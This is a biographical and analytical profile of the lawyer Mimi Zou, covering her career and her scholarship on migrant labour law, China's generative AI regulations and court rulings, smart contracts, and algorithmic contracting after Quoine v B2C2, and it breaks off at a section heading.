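# Mimi Zou: Career and Work on Chinese Law, Contracts and the Regulation of AI

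## Education, academic posts and present role

Mimi Zou is a lawyer and legal scholar who writes about Chinese law, contract law and the regulation of artificial intelligence. She held university posts in Hong Kong, England and Australia from 2014, and in 2026 she became a barrister in Sydney. According to *Mimi Zou*, her profile on the Tenth Floor Chambers website, she has a broad commercial, tax and regulatory practice, with particular expertise in commercial arbitration and in disputes about new technologies.

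Much of her recent academic work concerns generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to a request. Most chatbots run on a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. She also works on lawtech, the technology used to provide legal services, resolve disputes or run courts. She came to these subjects fairly late, as her doctorate and most of her early articles were about labour law.

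Zou has qualified in both branches of the legal profession, as a solicitor and as a barrister. In England and Wales, and in New South Wales, solicitors advise clients directly, draft documents and prepare cases. Barristers argue cases in court and write specialist opinions, usually after a solicitor has brought them in. They are self-employed and share premises and staff in groups called chambers. According to Tenth Floor Chambers' curriculum vitae *Mimi Zou*, from May 2026, she qualified as a lawyer in New South Wales in 2010 and as a solicitor in England and Wales in 2013, then joined the English bar in 2018 and the New South Wales bar in 2026. New members of the English bar must complete a period of supervised work before they can practise there as barristers, and the CV lists no such period. Her practice as a barrister therefore seems to begin in Sydney, where she has been a "reader",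 a new barrister in supervised training, since June 2026.

### Sydney, London and Oxford

Zou earned first-class honours degrees from the University of Sydney in economics and social sciences (2007, with the University Medal) and in law (2009). The student prizes she lists on her UNSW staff profile, *Professor Mimi Zou*, include Sydney's Kingsley Laffer award for work and organisational studies and a prize for labour law. In 2006, while still a student, she worked as an associate at the Australian Industrial Relations Commission, then the national tribunal for workplace disputes. The same year she began consulting for the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, and she continued in Beijing and Geneva until 2017. The earliest journal article she lists, written with Russell Lansbury in 2009, is about employment relations at Beijing Hyundai, the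 Korean carmaker's Chinese joint venture.

Zou was a summer clerk at Mallesons, a large Australian law firm, in Sydney and Hong Kong in 2007, and a trainee solicitor at Linklaters in London in 2009. She then went to Oxford on scholarships, where she completed the Bachelor of Civil Law (a master's-level degree) with distinction in 2011 and a doctorate in law in 2014.

### University posts, 2014 to 2026

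Zou's first full academic post was an assistant professorship at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, from 2014 to 2017. In these years she published on Chinese workplaces, including their safety laws and collective disputes, and on Hong Kong issues such as confidentiality and consent in HIV testing. The university gave her an award for innovation in teaching.

In 2017 she moved to St Hugh's College, Oxford, as a fellow in Chinese commercial law. The CV describes this as the first post in Chinese law at Oxford. It was a career development fellowship, according to the University of Oxford's *Dr Mimi Zou*, and her research there dealt with commercial law in China's digital economy and with Chinese investment abroad, especially under the Belt and Road Initiative, the Chinese government's programme of overseas infrastructure. She taught undergraduates contract, tort, labour law and legal research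 methods, and directed law studies at another Oxford college, Regent's Park. She also turned towards technology in this period, founding a research lab on dispute resolution in 2019 and co-founding a company, Deriskly, in 2020. She published two books on Chinese contract law, in 2018 and 2020.

From 2020 to 2022 Zou was an associate professor at the University of Reading, where she ran the postgraduate programmes in commercial law. She also returned to legal practice in 2020 as the first head of the China practice at Seven Pillars Law, an international firm headquartered in the Astana International Financial Centre in Kazakhstan. She built up the practice and advised companies and governments on cross-border deals, disputes and regulation, mostly in technology and finance. She held the role until 2023, by which time she had started her next academic post.

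Zou held the chair in commercial law at the University of Exeter from 2022 to 2024. She led the academics in commercial, corporate and private law, co-directed a research centre in commercial and corporate law, taught international arbitration and supervised six doctoral students. Several of her appointments to British and international advisory bodies date from the same years.

In May 2024 she became Head of the School of Private and Commercial Law at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney. In the university's announcement, *Mimi Zou appointed new Head of School*, she welcomed being back in Australia "after fifteen years abroad". The job was largely management. The school had 35 full-time academics and 70 to 80 casual ones, who taught the law of contracts, companies, property and civil wrongs. Zou kept some teaching, in contract law and in a postgraduate course on AI law and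 governance. She also led a partnership with AMP, an Australian financial services company, that produced the company's principles for responsible AI and a framework for monitoring its use of AI.

Most of her main awards came in the second half of this career. She received a British Academy Talent Development Award in 2021 and states on her staff profile that she was the first legal scholar to do so. In 2024 she received a Global Australian Award for Technology, which Law Society of NSW's *Professor Mimi Zou* (2025) links to her research and policy work on AI governance, legal technology and innovation. In 2025 she became a fellow of the Australian Academy of Law and won the Flos Greig Trailblazer Award, which the trade publication *Lawyers Weekly* gives to women who drive innovation in the legal industry. The prize is named after the first woman to enter the legal profession in Australia,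 in 1905. *Driving change in the legal profession* (Steele, 2025) reports that the prize recognised Zou's influence in law and technology, as well as an event she had led at the New South Wales Parliament, which brought together 100 legal leaders to mark women's contributions to the law.

### The present role

Zou's move to the bar is clear enough, but it is less clear whether she still has a post at UNSW. Her CV of May 2026 shows the headship ending that year, and the only later position it lists is at Tenth Floor Chambers. However, UNSW's *Faculty Leadership* page listed her among the heads of school at the end of May 2026. In late July the welcome message on *Private and Commercial Law*, the school's home page, still carried her signature as head, and her staff profile still gave that title in November.

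Most likely, UNSW has not updated these pages. The staff profile mentions her call to the English bar but not to the Sydney bar, which by November was about five months old. It also describes her as still co-editing a commentary on the European Union's AI Act, which the CV already lists as a 2026 publication. However, UNSW does not appear to have announced a successor. Leaving the headship would not necessarily end her professorship, since the two are separate positions, and IPIE's *Mimi Zou*, a member page of the International Panel on the Information Environment, gives her both titles. The best evidence suggests that Zou is a practising barrister in Sydney and has given up, or is giving up, the headship. She may or may not remain a professor at UNSW.

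### Migrant workers and the law of visas

Zou's doctoral thesis, *The legal construction of migrant work relations*, is about how labour migration law shapes relations between migrant workers and their employers in advanced industrialised countries. In a 2015 article drawn from the same research, *The Legal Construction of Hyper-Dependence and Hyper-Precarity in Migrant Work Relations*, she argues that immigration law not only decides who may enter a country and who must leave, but also gives each migrant a personal legal status that helps to make them vulnerable at work.

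Any employee depends on an employer for wages, but a local employee who is badly treated can resign and look for another job, and employers know it. If a migrant's visa depends on sponsorship by one employer, resignation or dismissal also puts at risk the right to work in the country, and perhaps the right to stay there. The employer doesn't need to threaten anything for this to have an effect, because both sides know the terms of the visa. The migrant may well put up with underpayment or unsafe conditions that a local colleague in the same job would refuse.

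Zou calls this "hyper-dependence". In a companion article, *Immigration Law as Labour Market Regulation*, also from 2015, she defines it as a migrant worker's "extreme dependence on and subordination to her sponsor/employer" for legal authorisation to work. She calls the insecurity that goes with such a status "hyper-precarity". Her example is Australia's subclass 457 visa, a temporary scheme under which employers sponsored skilled workers from abroad.

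China's rules for foreign workers had a similar design. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2016), a foreigner's permit tied the holder to a named employer and a particular area, and any work beyond its scope was illegal. Zou also wrote about these rules in a 2017 chapter on migrant precarity under China's new immigration law.

There is a reasonable case for tied visas, because sponsorship gives the government an identifiable employer to hold responsible for pay and conditions and keeps migrants in the jobs for which the country admitted them. Zou notes that policymakers promote temporary schemes as good for the host state, the home state and the migrants. The effect of the tie must also vary a lot, since a software engineer with other sponsors available has much less to fear from a bad employer than a cook in a country town. These points affect how strict the tie should be, but they don't refute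 the claim that it gives workers reason to fear a bad employer.

Zou's later work on the subject is about loosening this tie. Two articles, from 2017 and 2018, have "exit and voice" in their titles, the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving and complaining, the two things people can do about bad treatment. Hyper-dependence makes it harder to leave, and a worker who fears dismissal will hesitate to complain. Australian policy has since moved in this direction. The government closed the 457 scheme to new applicants in 2018, and from July 2024 it gave sponsored workers who had left a job up to 180 days at a time to find another sponsor.

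### Drivers and delivery riders

In 2017 Zou turned to the legal status of another group of workers, drivers who find passengers through apps. *The Regulatory Challenges of 'Uberization' in China* is about whether the law should classify these drivers as employees. Courts in several countries had just begun to hear such cases.

Classification matters a great deal in China because it determines a worker's legal protections. The labour statutes protect employees through measures that include limits on working hours, compensation for dismissal and social insurance to which the employer must contribute. Someone who merely supplies a service has whatever the contract provides. Under a government notice of 2005, the main questions are whether the worker follows the company's rules and accepts its management, and whether the work forms part of the company's business. Ride-hailing drivers are hard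 to classify under this test. They often supply their own cars and decide when to log on, which looks like self-employment. But the platform typically sets the fare, allocates the passengers and can remove a driver whose ratings fall, which looks a lot like management. A test with only two outcomes, employee or not, will give many drivers too much protection or too little.

The Chinese government later compromised. China Justice Observer's *Ride-hailing Drivers in China* (2022) explains that in August 2021 the government classified the drivers as independent contractors but told platforms to treat them like employees in certain respects. It excused the platforms from social insurance contributions, which are among an employer's most expensive duties and fund one of the most valuable protections for drivers who are injured or grow old.

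Zou returned to platform work in 2025 with *Platform Fissurisation and Regulatory Challenges in China's Gig Economy*, an article with Y. Wang about food delivery. "Fissured" is a term from labour economics for workplaces in which a leading company hands work to contractors and so avoids being the legal employer of the people who do it. Zou had already used the idea in a 2017 chapter on the notion of the employer in Chinese law. In food delivery, for example, a platform may have a local contractor recruit and pay the riders in a district, while the platform's software still assigns the orders and sets the delivery times. Ride-hailing disputes are over whether the driver has an employer at all, whereas a delivery rider may clearly be an employee but struggle to establish whose, because one company signs the contract and another directs the work.

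## China's rules for generative AI

When a chatbot or an image generator produces something unlawful, the blame could fall on the person who typed the request, the company that runs the service or the company that built the model. China was one of the first countries to write rules about this. Zou's main publication on AI regulation, *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (2025), is about these rules. She wrote it with Lu Zhang of the China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing. The paper analyses the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (the Interim Measures), in force since 15 August 2023. Zou and Zhang describe the Interim Measures as the first binding legal instrument in the world aimed specifically at generative AI.

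The Measures are an example of "vertical" regulation, in which lawmakers write separate rules for each kind of technology. China had already issued rules for recommendation algorithms in 2021 and for "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other synthetic media, in 2022. The European Union took a "horizontal" approach with its AI Act of 2024, which puts nearly all uses of AI under one statute. Vertical rules are quick to make and replace, but they accumulate and overlap. A horizontal law takes longer to make and can become outdated. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU had to add a category for general-purpose models to a draft that had sorted AI systems by the risks of their uses.

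### From draft to rule in three months

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator, published a draft of the Measures on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final version with six other government bodies in July, about three months after the draft, whereas a national law can take several years.

The final text was much milder than the draft. According to the Library of Congress's *China* (2023), the regulators dropped a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000) and a duty to make users register under their real names. They also required a security assessment only for certain services, whereas the draft had required one for all. Zou and Zhang add that the draft gave providers three months to retrain a model after discovering unlawful output. Providers must still retrain the model, but the final text sets no deadline.

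The most important change was a narrower scope. The draft covered much more than services for the public, but the final Measures exclude companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank, for example, can give its staff a chatbot without falling under the Measures. Zou and Zhang cite Article 3 for this exclusion, but it is in Article 2, as the translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) shows.

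Zou and Zhang read these changes as a shift from security towards development. The Measures give the two aims equal weight. Some Chinese scholars wanted such a shift. Wang Liming, for example, had argued that China's greatest danger was falling behind technologically. Zou and Zhang also point out that Article 1 cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress as a legal basis. This is weak evidence, because Article 1 lists three laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information before that one. The narrower scope is much stronger evidence for their reading.

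### What providers and users must do

The Measures apply to service providers, meaning anyone who offers the public a service that uses generative AI. Article 22 includes services provided through a programming interface, so a company that builds a model and sells access to app makers can also be a provider.

Before 2023, Chinese law distinguished producers of online content from the platforms that carried it. A producer was directly liable for unlawful content, while a platform was liable only if it knew or should have known about it. Article 9 ended this distinction for generative AI by making providers responsible as "producers of online information content". No earlier Chinese regulation had treated AI companies this way.

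As producers, providers must keep prohibited content out of what their systems generate. Article 4 lists this content, which ranges from material that incites subversion to false information. Providers must use training data from lawful sources and label generated content such as images and video. They also have duties much like those of a platform. When they discover illegal content, Article 14 requires them to stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. They must run a complaints channel, protect users' data and guard against addiction among minors.

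Two of these duties draw on the earlier vertical rules. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice includes most public chatbots. The provider tells the regulator its algorithm's type and purpose, submits a self-assessment and updates the filing within ten days of any change. Zou and Zhang note that the rules leave unclear how a filing affects liability. Article 12 requires providers to follow the deep synthesis rules on labelling. These require an unobtrusive mark on all output and a conspicuous one where the content could confuse the public, but they don't define confusion.

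Users have much lighter duties. Article 4 applies to them too, but the specific penalties in Article 21 are for providers. If a user does something illegal with a chatbot, Article 14 (which Zou and Zhang cite as Article 10) requires the provider to warn the user, restrict the service or end it. A user who thinks a provider has broken the rules can complain to the authorities under Article 18, and Article 15 requires providers to handle complaints. However, the Measures give users no right of appeal if a provider wrongly cuts them off.

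### The argument over responsibility

Zou and Zhang cite Chinese scholars who think the double duty is excessive. Yao and Li argue that it is too onerous for providers and bad for the industry's development, and Xu Wei points out that earlier regulations kept the two roles separate.

Zou and Zhang defend treating providers as producers. They argue that a user's prompt only partly determines an output, because the provider has already shaped the output by training and fine-tuning the model. This shows that a chatbot company is more than a host like a video site, which plays no part in making the films its users upload, but not that the company controls each output as an author controls a text. Training changes how often a model makes false statements, but nobody at the company can foresee a particular one.

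Their own criticisms of the Measures partly address this point. They think providers carry too much responsibility for content that users have largely directed, and they want users to have duties that vary with the amount of human input and the intended use. For providers, they propose safe harbours, which are rules that free a provider from liability if it has met stated conditions. They take this idea from the legal scholar Shen Weiwei. Their model is the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, under which an internet company is not liable for infringing material that its users post if, among other conditions, it promptly removes the material after a valid notice.

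The analogy is imperfect because a website can delete the one copy it stores, but a chatbot may generate the same falsehood again in different words. Xiong offers a partial answer in *生成式人工智能平台的著作权侵权责任*, an article on copyright. He suggests that the provider's duty to act could extend to changing the model's parameters if a particular prompt reliably reproduces infringing content.

Zou and Zhang also object that the Measures treat developers of foundation models, the large general models on which other companies build, the same as "downstream" companies that turn these models into services. They would give developers room to experiment and put downstream services under closer scrutiny. One argument for this is that a downstream company knows much more about how people will use its product. But the proposal fits badly with their defence of producer status, which is based on training, because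 the developer does most of it. If companies are responsible because they influence the output, developers should probably carry more of the responsibility. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

Their last major criticism is that the Measures let regulators punish a provider but have no rules for a person or company that wants to sue one for compensation. Claimants must rely on mainland China's Civil Code, adopted in 2020, which governs contracts, torts and other private law. Zou and Zhang want legislation to specify how courts should assess damages and who must prove what, because an outsider can rarely find out why a model produced a given sentence.

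### A false claim about a restaurant

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write that a restaurant chain serves spoiled meat, knowing this is false, and posts the result on social media.

Article 4 of the Measures forbids both the falsehood and the harm to the chain's reputation. Regulators could warn the company that runs the chatbot, order it to correct the problem or, in a serious case, suspend the service. The company would have to retrain its model, report the incident and take action against the user. The chain could complain, but the Measures don't provide compensation, so it would have to sue for that under the Civil Code. The user would be the obvious defendant. A Beijing court decided a similar case in 2026. According to MLex's *Beijing court rejects AI defense in defamation case* (2026), it held a person liable for spreading an AI-generated video that damaged a livestreaming company's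 reputation, and rejected the defense that AI had made the video.

Under Zou and Zhang's proposal, more of the responsibility would shift to the user, who asked for the lie. The chatbot company would still count as a producer, but would not be liable if it had met the safe harbour's conditions, for instance by blocking the claim soon after the chain complained. A separate company that had built the underlying model would have lighter duties. If the chain sued either company, legislation would specify what the chain had to prove and which losses it could recover.

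The right outcome would be less clear if the user had asked an honest question about the chain and the chatbot had invented the spoiled meat. Nobody would have asked for the false claim, and a safe harbour could leave the chain with no one to sue for the harm done before it complained. Zou and Zhang call for clearer guidelines on harm that arises from the interaction between prompts and models, but they don't propose any.

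### What the courts decided

Chinese courts had begun to answer these questions before the article appeared. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a website that generated pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, when users typed his name. *China GenAI Litigation Update* (Ran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the court found infringement without asking whether the company was at fault or could have prevented it, and considered fault only when it assessed damages. The company had to block such images and pay 10,000 yuan, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). In assessing fault, the court relied partly on the company's failure to label its images and to provide a complaints channel, both of which the Measures require. Zou and Zhang submitted their article six months later but don't mention the case. The ruling weakens their claim that the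 Measures neglect private lawsuits, because the court had already used the Measures' administrative duties to help decide one.

In September 2024, the Hangzhou Internet Court treated an AI provider more like a platform, whereas the Guangzhou court had treated one much like a producer. Users of the platform in the Hangzhou case had uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train small add-on models that could reproduce him. The court reasoned that the users had decided what to generate and that the platform had no general duty to screen everything in advance. It held the platform liable only for contributing to the infringement, because the platform had not taken reasonable care. Ran and colleagues explain that the relevant factors included how famous the character was, how the platform made money and what precautions it had taken. The two rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the facts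 also differed.

The same Hangzhou court later heard a case about a "hallucination", a false statement that a model presents as fact. A chatbot had invented a campus for a real university, and the man who had asked about the university sued for nearly 10,000 yuan. The court dismissed the claim. It classified the chatbot as a service, so strict liability for defective products did not apply, and the user had to prove fault and actual harm. He could show no harm because the error had not affected his later decisions, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*. The court must have ruled by 29 December 2025, when it published the case according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, although Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the ruling to January 2026.

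Providers have done worse when a hallucination damaged someone's reputation. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that the court held the provider liable without imposing strict liability. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) reports that a court, in what may be the same dispute, ordered the technology company Baidu to apologise after its AI answers falsely stated that a lawyer had gone to prison.

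On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court gave judges national guidance on AI disputes in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), which comes close to what Zou and Zhang proposed. Liability requires fault unless a statute provides otherwise. Under Article 7, a provider is liable for output that harms someone's reputation or privacy if it fails to act promptly after a notice containing preliminary evidence and the complainant's identity. A user who maliciously prompts a chatbot to produce such content is also liable. The restaurant chain could therefore sue the user immediately, and could sue the chatbot company if the company ignored a notice.

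This is a safe harbour in substance, and People's Court Daily, the court's newspaper, describes it as one. Its article *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) adds that judges may still hold a provider liable without notice if the provider ignored an obvious infringement. Otherwise, the victim of a hallucination will probably recover nothing for harm done before notice. The guidance also leaves the Measures in place, so a provider that owes no damages may still face action by a regulator.

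Zou and Zhang's other proposals have made less progress. On the burden of proof, Zhao notes in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that a developer that denies copyright infringement may have to produce evidence about its training data and how its model works. Zou and Zhang wanted this kind of rule, but it applies only to copyright cases. Under the guidance, judges are to distinguish between general and specialised models and between developers, providers and users, but they must work out the legal consequences themselves. A case from May 2026 suggests that services with a narrow purpose are easier to judge. Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that a Hangzhou appeal court ordered two AI service providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake product endorsements.

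Damages remain the least settled issue. Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, argues that providers should not pay for downstream harm. On this view, the chatbot company would owe little for a false statement that only the user had seen, and the user would be liable for any harm that followed from posting it. The guidance also has limited legal force. Zhao explains that it sets out how courts should apply existing law, but is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation.

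### Later rules and the missing AI law

Regulators have continued with the vertical approach. The draft labelling rules that Zou and Zhang describe became final in March 2025 and took effect that September, together with a mandatory technical standard. Providers must add visible labels to certain kinds of content and hidden labels to the file's metadata, and platforms must check for them. Users who post AI-generated content must declare it, a more definite duty than any they have under the Interim Measures. In 2026 regulators added rules for chatbots that imitate people, according to Xie, Ren and Zhou's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

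An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, brought AI into that statute for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical rules and risk monitoring. It does not address compensation. The amendment also raised the highest fines under the law to 10 million yuan. This matters for providers because Article 21 of the Measures refers to the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law, so the regulators' decision to drop the 100,000 yuan fine in 2023 was less lenient than it appeared.

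China still has no general AI law. The State Council, China's central government, put one on its legislative plan in June 2023, and Zou and Zhang expected it to take a few years. They wanted it to merge the overlapping rules and define each party's liability. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 an official of the state planning agency promised to speed up work on basic and comprehensive AI legislation. The agency had made a similar promise in July.

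### Lessons for and from other countries

Zou and Zhang contrast China's lack of civil liability rules with the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive. The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025, a month after the article appeared, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, unlike the Hangzhou court. But it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, not damage to a restaurant chain's reputation, on which China now has more specific guidance than the EU.

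Zou and Zhang think China's vertical approach could work elsewhere, along with algorithm disclosure, labelling and technical standards. They doubt the model as a whole would suit countries with more open information environments. The distinction is sound, though some of the tools are harder to separate from China's politics than others. A label that marks a picture as AI-generated serves much the same purpose anywhere. But the filing system selects services by their capacity to influence public opinion, and a country with strong protections for free speech would need a different test.

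Zou returned to the subject in *Navigating China's Regulatory Approach to Generative AI* (2025), the ninth chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of Generative AI and the Law*. She edited the handbook with Cristina Poncibò, Martin Ebers and Ryan Calo. She and Ebers have also edited a commentary on the EU's AI Act, though her CV and staff profile differ on whether it has been published.

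## Contracts made by software

Zou's two books on contract law are about agreements between people and companies in mainland China. The 2018 book explains the law under the 1999 Contract Law, and the 2020 book covers what changed when the Civil Code replaced that statute. A 2022 article discusses when Covid-19 excused a business from performing a contract under the Code. The main rule is force majeure, which covers events that the parties could not foresee, avoid or overcome. A factory that the authorities closed during an outbreak could probably rely on it if it had signed the contract before the pandemic. A shop that had only lost customers would have a much weaker case, although a separate rule on changed circumstances lets a court adjust or end a contract that has become clearly unfair.

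These rules assume that a party can stop performing and that a judge can decide afterwards whether the reason was good enough. A smart contract is computer code that carries out a transaction when set conditions are met. It does this even if circumstances have changed, so a party cannot stop performing.

### Code alongside the law

Most smart contracts run on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator, so its entries are very hard to alter. For example, AXA's flight insurance product Fizzy automatically paid customers whose flights were more than two hours late. Customers didn't have to file a claim or trust the insurer to honour it. Some enthusiasts concluded that code could replace much of contract law, or put whole markets beyond the reach of governments.

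Zou rejects this idea in *Code* (2020), a review of two books on blockchain. She uses the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's framework of four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture (the design of the physical or technical environment). Drivers slow down because of speeding fines, their passengers' disapproval, the price of fuel and speed bumps. On the internet, the architecture is computer code. Lessig argued that the four forces have to be considered together, because a change in one alters their combined effect.

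The first book, *Blockchain and the Law* by Primavera De Filippi and Aaron Wright, predicts that power will shift from governments to "lex cryptographia", a body of rules that blockchain networks create and enforce through their own code. Zou thinks the book treats code and law as too sharply opposed and relies too much on hypothetical uses. She is more sympathetic to Kevin Werbach's *The New Architecture of Trust*, which argues that blockchain changes whom people must trust but still depends on the law to work.

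Both books discuss the collapse of The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of smart contracts. Weeks after its launch, a hacker used a flaw in the code to take more than a third of its money. The code permitted the transfer, so it did not break the fund's own rules. The developers of Ethereum, the blockchain on which the fund ran, recovered the money by persuading most of the network to switch to a version of the ledger that cancelled the transfer. *In Code(r) We Trust?* (2019), by Zou, Cheng and Soria Heredia, concludes that smart contracts move trust to the people who write the code. Fizzy also depended on trusting people, though on a smaller scale, because somebody outside the blockchain had to supply accurate flight times.

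Zou also supports her argument with relational contract theory, which studies contracts as part of the parties' wider dealings. The sociologist of law Stewart Macaulay found in the 1960s that businesses relied on social norms more than on their legal rights. He later distinguished the "paper deal", what the contract says, from the "real deal", what the parties expect of each other. Hugh Collins adds that firms often treat the formal contract as insurance in case the relationship breaks down. Karen Levy applies these ideas to smart contracts and points out that people sometimes write vague terms on purpose or choose to overlook a breach.

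Zou gives the example of a tenant five years into a ten-year commercial lease who can't pay the rent on time. The landlord may accept late payment, or waive a few months' rent, because a good tenant is worth keeping. In Lessig's terms, the market and social norms have softened the effect of the law. Zou argues that a smart contract would not give the parties this choice.

This claim is a little too strong. The landlord could send the rent back, or the programmer could include a pause button. De Filippi and Wright suggest something similar, code that takes input from a person before it executes. But each of these fixes depends on somebody's goodwill or judgment, which the code was supposed to make unnecessary. The example therefore still supports Zou's main claim that code works alongside the other three forces. It also suggests that smart contracts suit a single payout on a delayed flight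 much better than a ten-year lease.

### From carrying out a deal to making one

A smart contract may simply carry out terms that people have already agreed. In an algorithmic contract, a party uses an algorithm to decide whether to be bound, or on what terms. Zou considered the two technologies together in *Contracting and Contract Law in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a book she edited with Martin Ebers and Cristina Poncibò. Her own chapter is about smart contracts that use AI, which she calls "hyper-autonomous contracting systems", and how to regulate them.

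Her fullest treatment of what happens when such contracts go wrong is *Resolving Wrongs in Algorithmic Contracting* (Cheong and Zou, 2025), an article written with her UNSW colleague May Fong Cheong. It starts from *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a Singapore Court of Appeal case about cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs made overnight at an absurd price.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

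Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, which means it constantly offered to buy and sell so that other users could trade. Its software set these offers by looking up prices on other exchanges. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the software, which lost access to the outside prices and stopped placing orders. Over the next six days the existing offers to trade ether for bitcoin ran out.

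Two users, the firm Pulsar and a man named Yu Tomita, were trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. The exchange continually estimated whether such borrowers could repay, based on the offers then available. Because so few offers were left, its system wrongly treated the two as unable to repay and automatically began buying ether on their behalf, at the best available price, to pay off the loans.

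The best available price came from B2C2, a trading company whose software normally based its prices on the other offers on the exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for 1 ether so the software could keep running if there were too few offers. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold roughly 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market price it would have received about 12.4 bitcoin. The exchange had spent some 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which owned about 13.5.

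Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible.

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, the rule that one party's error can sometimes undo a contract. Singapore has two versions of the rule. Under the common law, the contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Under equity, a body of law that developed to soften the common law, a court can choose to set the contract aside if the other side should have known of the mistake, even if it did not, and also behaved unconscionably.

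Four of the five judges rejected the defence. They held that Pulsar and Tomita had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a mistake about a term of the trades. The majority also considered what B2C2 had known. They looked to the knowledge of its programmer, Boonen, from the time he wrote the software until the trades took place, because the software was deterministic, meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken person would accept his fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from this. They accepted the trial judge's findings that he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 and keep its software running, and had thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. His email didn't count against him because he sent it after the trades.

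Jonathan Mance, a former UK Supreme Court judge, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. In his view, such a trader would obviously have recognised a breakdown, since Boonen himself did so almost at once. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He agreed that the common law version of mistake did not apply, but would have let Quoine undo the trades in equity, which can also protect innocent people who have since bought the assets.

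Mance's test seems fairer on these facts. Under the majority's approach, Boonen benefited from not having considered in detail when an extreme price might apply, which gives other programmers little reason to think hard about it. But the majority had a serious point about certainty. Both sides had agreed to trade through software without any right to review the results, and automated traders act on a completed deal immediately. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

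Quoine could also have avoided the dispute with a clear term allowing it to cancel trades at abnormal prices. It had posted something similar in a risk statement on its website, but the court held that this was not part of the contract because Quoine had not told users that their terms had changed. Mance replied that parties could usually have prevented a mistake with better drafting, but that the law helps them anyway.

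### When nobody can foresee the output

Cheong and Zou think the majority's approach is workable for deterministic software, because what the program does is directly linked to what the programmer intended. They argue that it does not work for non-deterministic systems, which can give different outputs for the same input. Many of these systems use machine learning, and some change as they take in new data. Their developers may be unable to predict or explain a particular price. A court that considers only what the programmer knew will often find that the programmer knew nothing about the price, however outrageous it was.

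This is a good objection to the majority's test but a weaker one to the doctrine of mistake as a whole. Mance's test doesn't depend on what the programmer foresaw, so it would work equally well for a machine-learning system that sold ether at 250 times its value. The stronger reason to look beyond mistake is that software can treat people unfairly without anyone making an error. A pricing model might learn to charge poorer customers more because they rarely complain, while working as its owner had hoped.

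Cheong and Zou therefore turn to unconscionability, a group of doctrines that let a court undo or refuse to enforce a bargain because one side unfairly exploited the other. They begin with the versions judges developed in equity.

In Australia, the leading case is *Commercial Bank of Australia v Amadio* (1983), about an elderly couple with limited English who guaranteed their son's business debts. The weaker party must have a "special disadvantage" that seriously affects their ability to judge their own interests, and the stronger party must knowingly take advantage of it. English law is similar but also requires the deal to be oppressive. Singapore requires an "infirmity", such as a serious physical, mental or emotional weakness.

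These tests fit algorithmic contracts badly. A healthy, well-educated customer may have no idea how a model set a price, but that lack of knowledge is hardly an infirmity. The company may never deal with the customer directly, so it may not know of any weakness. Exploitation also normally implies some moral fault, whereas a model may produce exploitative terms that nobody intended.

Cheong and Zou propose that courts ask what the company should have known about its users as a group. They imagine a travel insurer whose model sets premiums from weather reports, travel warnings and social media. The model may quote different prices to identical customers, and it keeps no record that would explain why. In their view, the insurer ought to know that its customers can't understand or challenge the results. If the insurer provides no explanation, human oversight or way to opt out, a court could treat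 this as exploitation.

The difficulty is that almost everyone who buys insurance knows less about it than the insurer, and the judges in *Amadio* used the word "special" to exclude such ordinary inequalities. In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013), a later case about a gambler and a casino, Australia's High Court also required more than proof that the stronger party should have known of the other's disadvantage. Cheong and Zou acknowledge that equity would have to adapt, and they have more confidence in legislation.

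### Two statutory remedies

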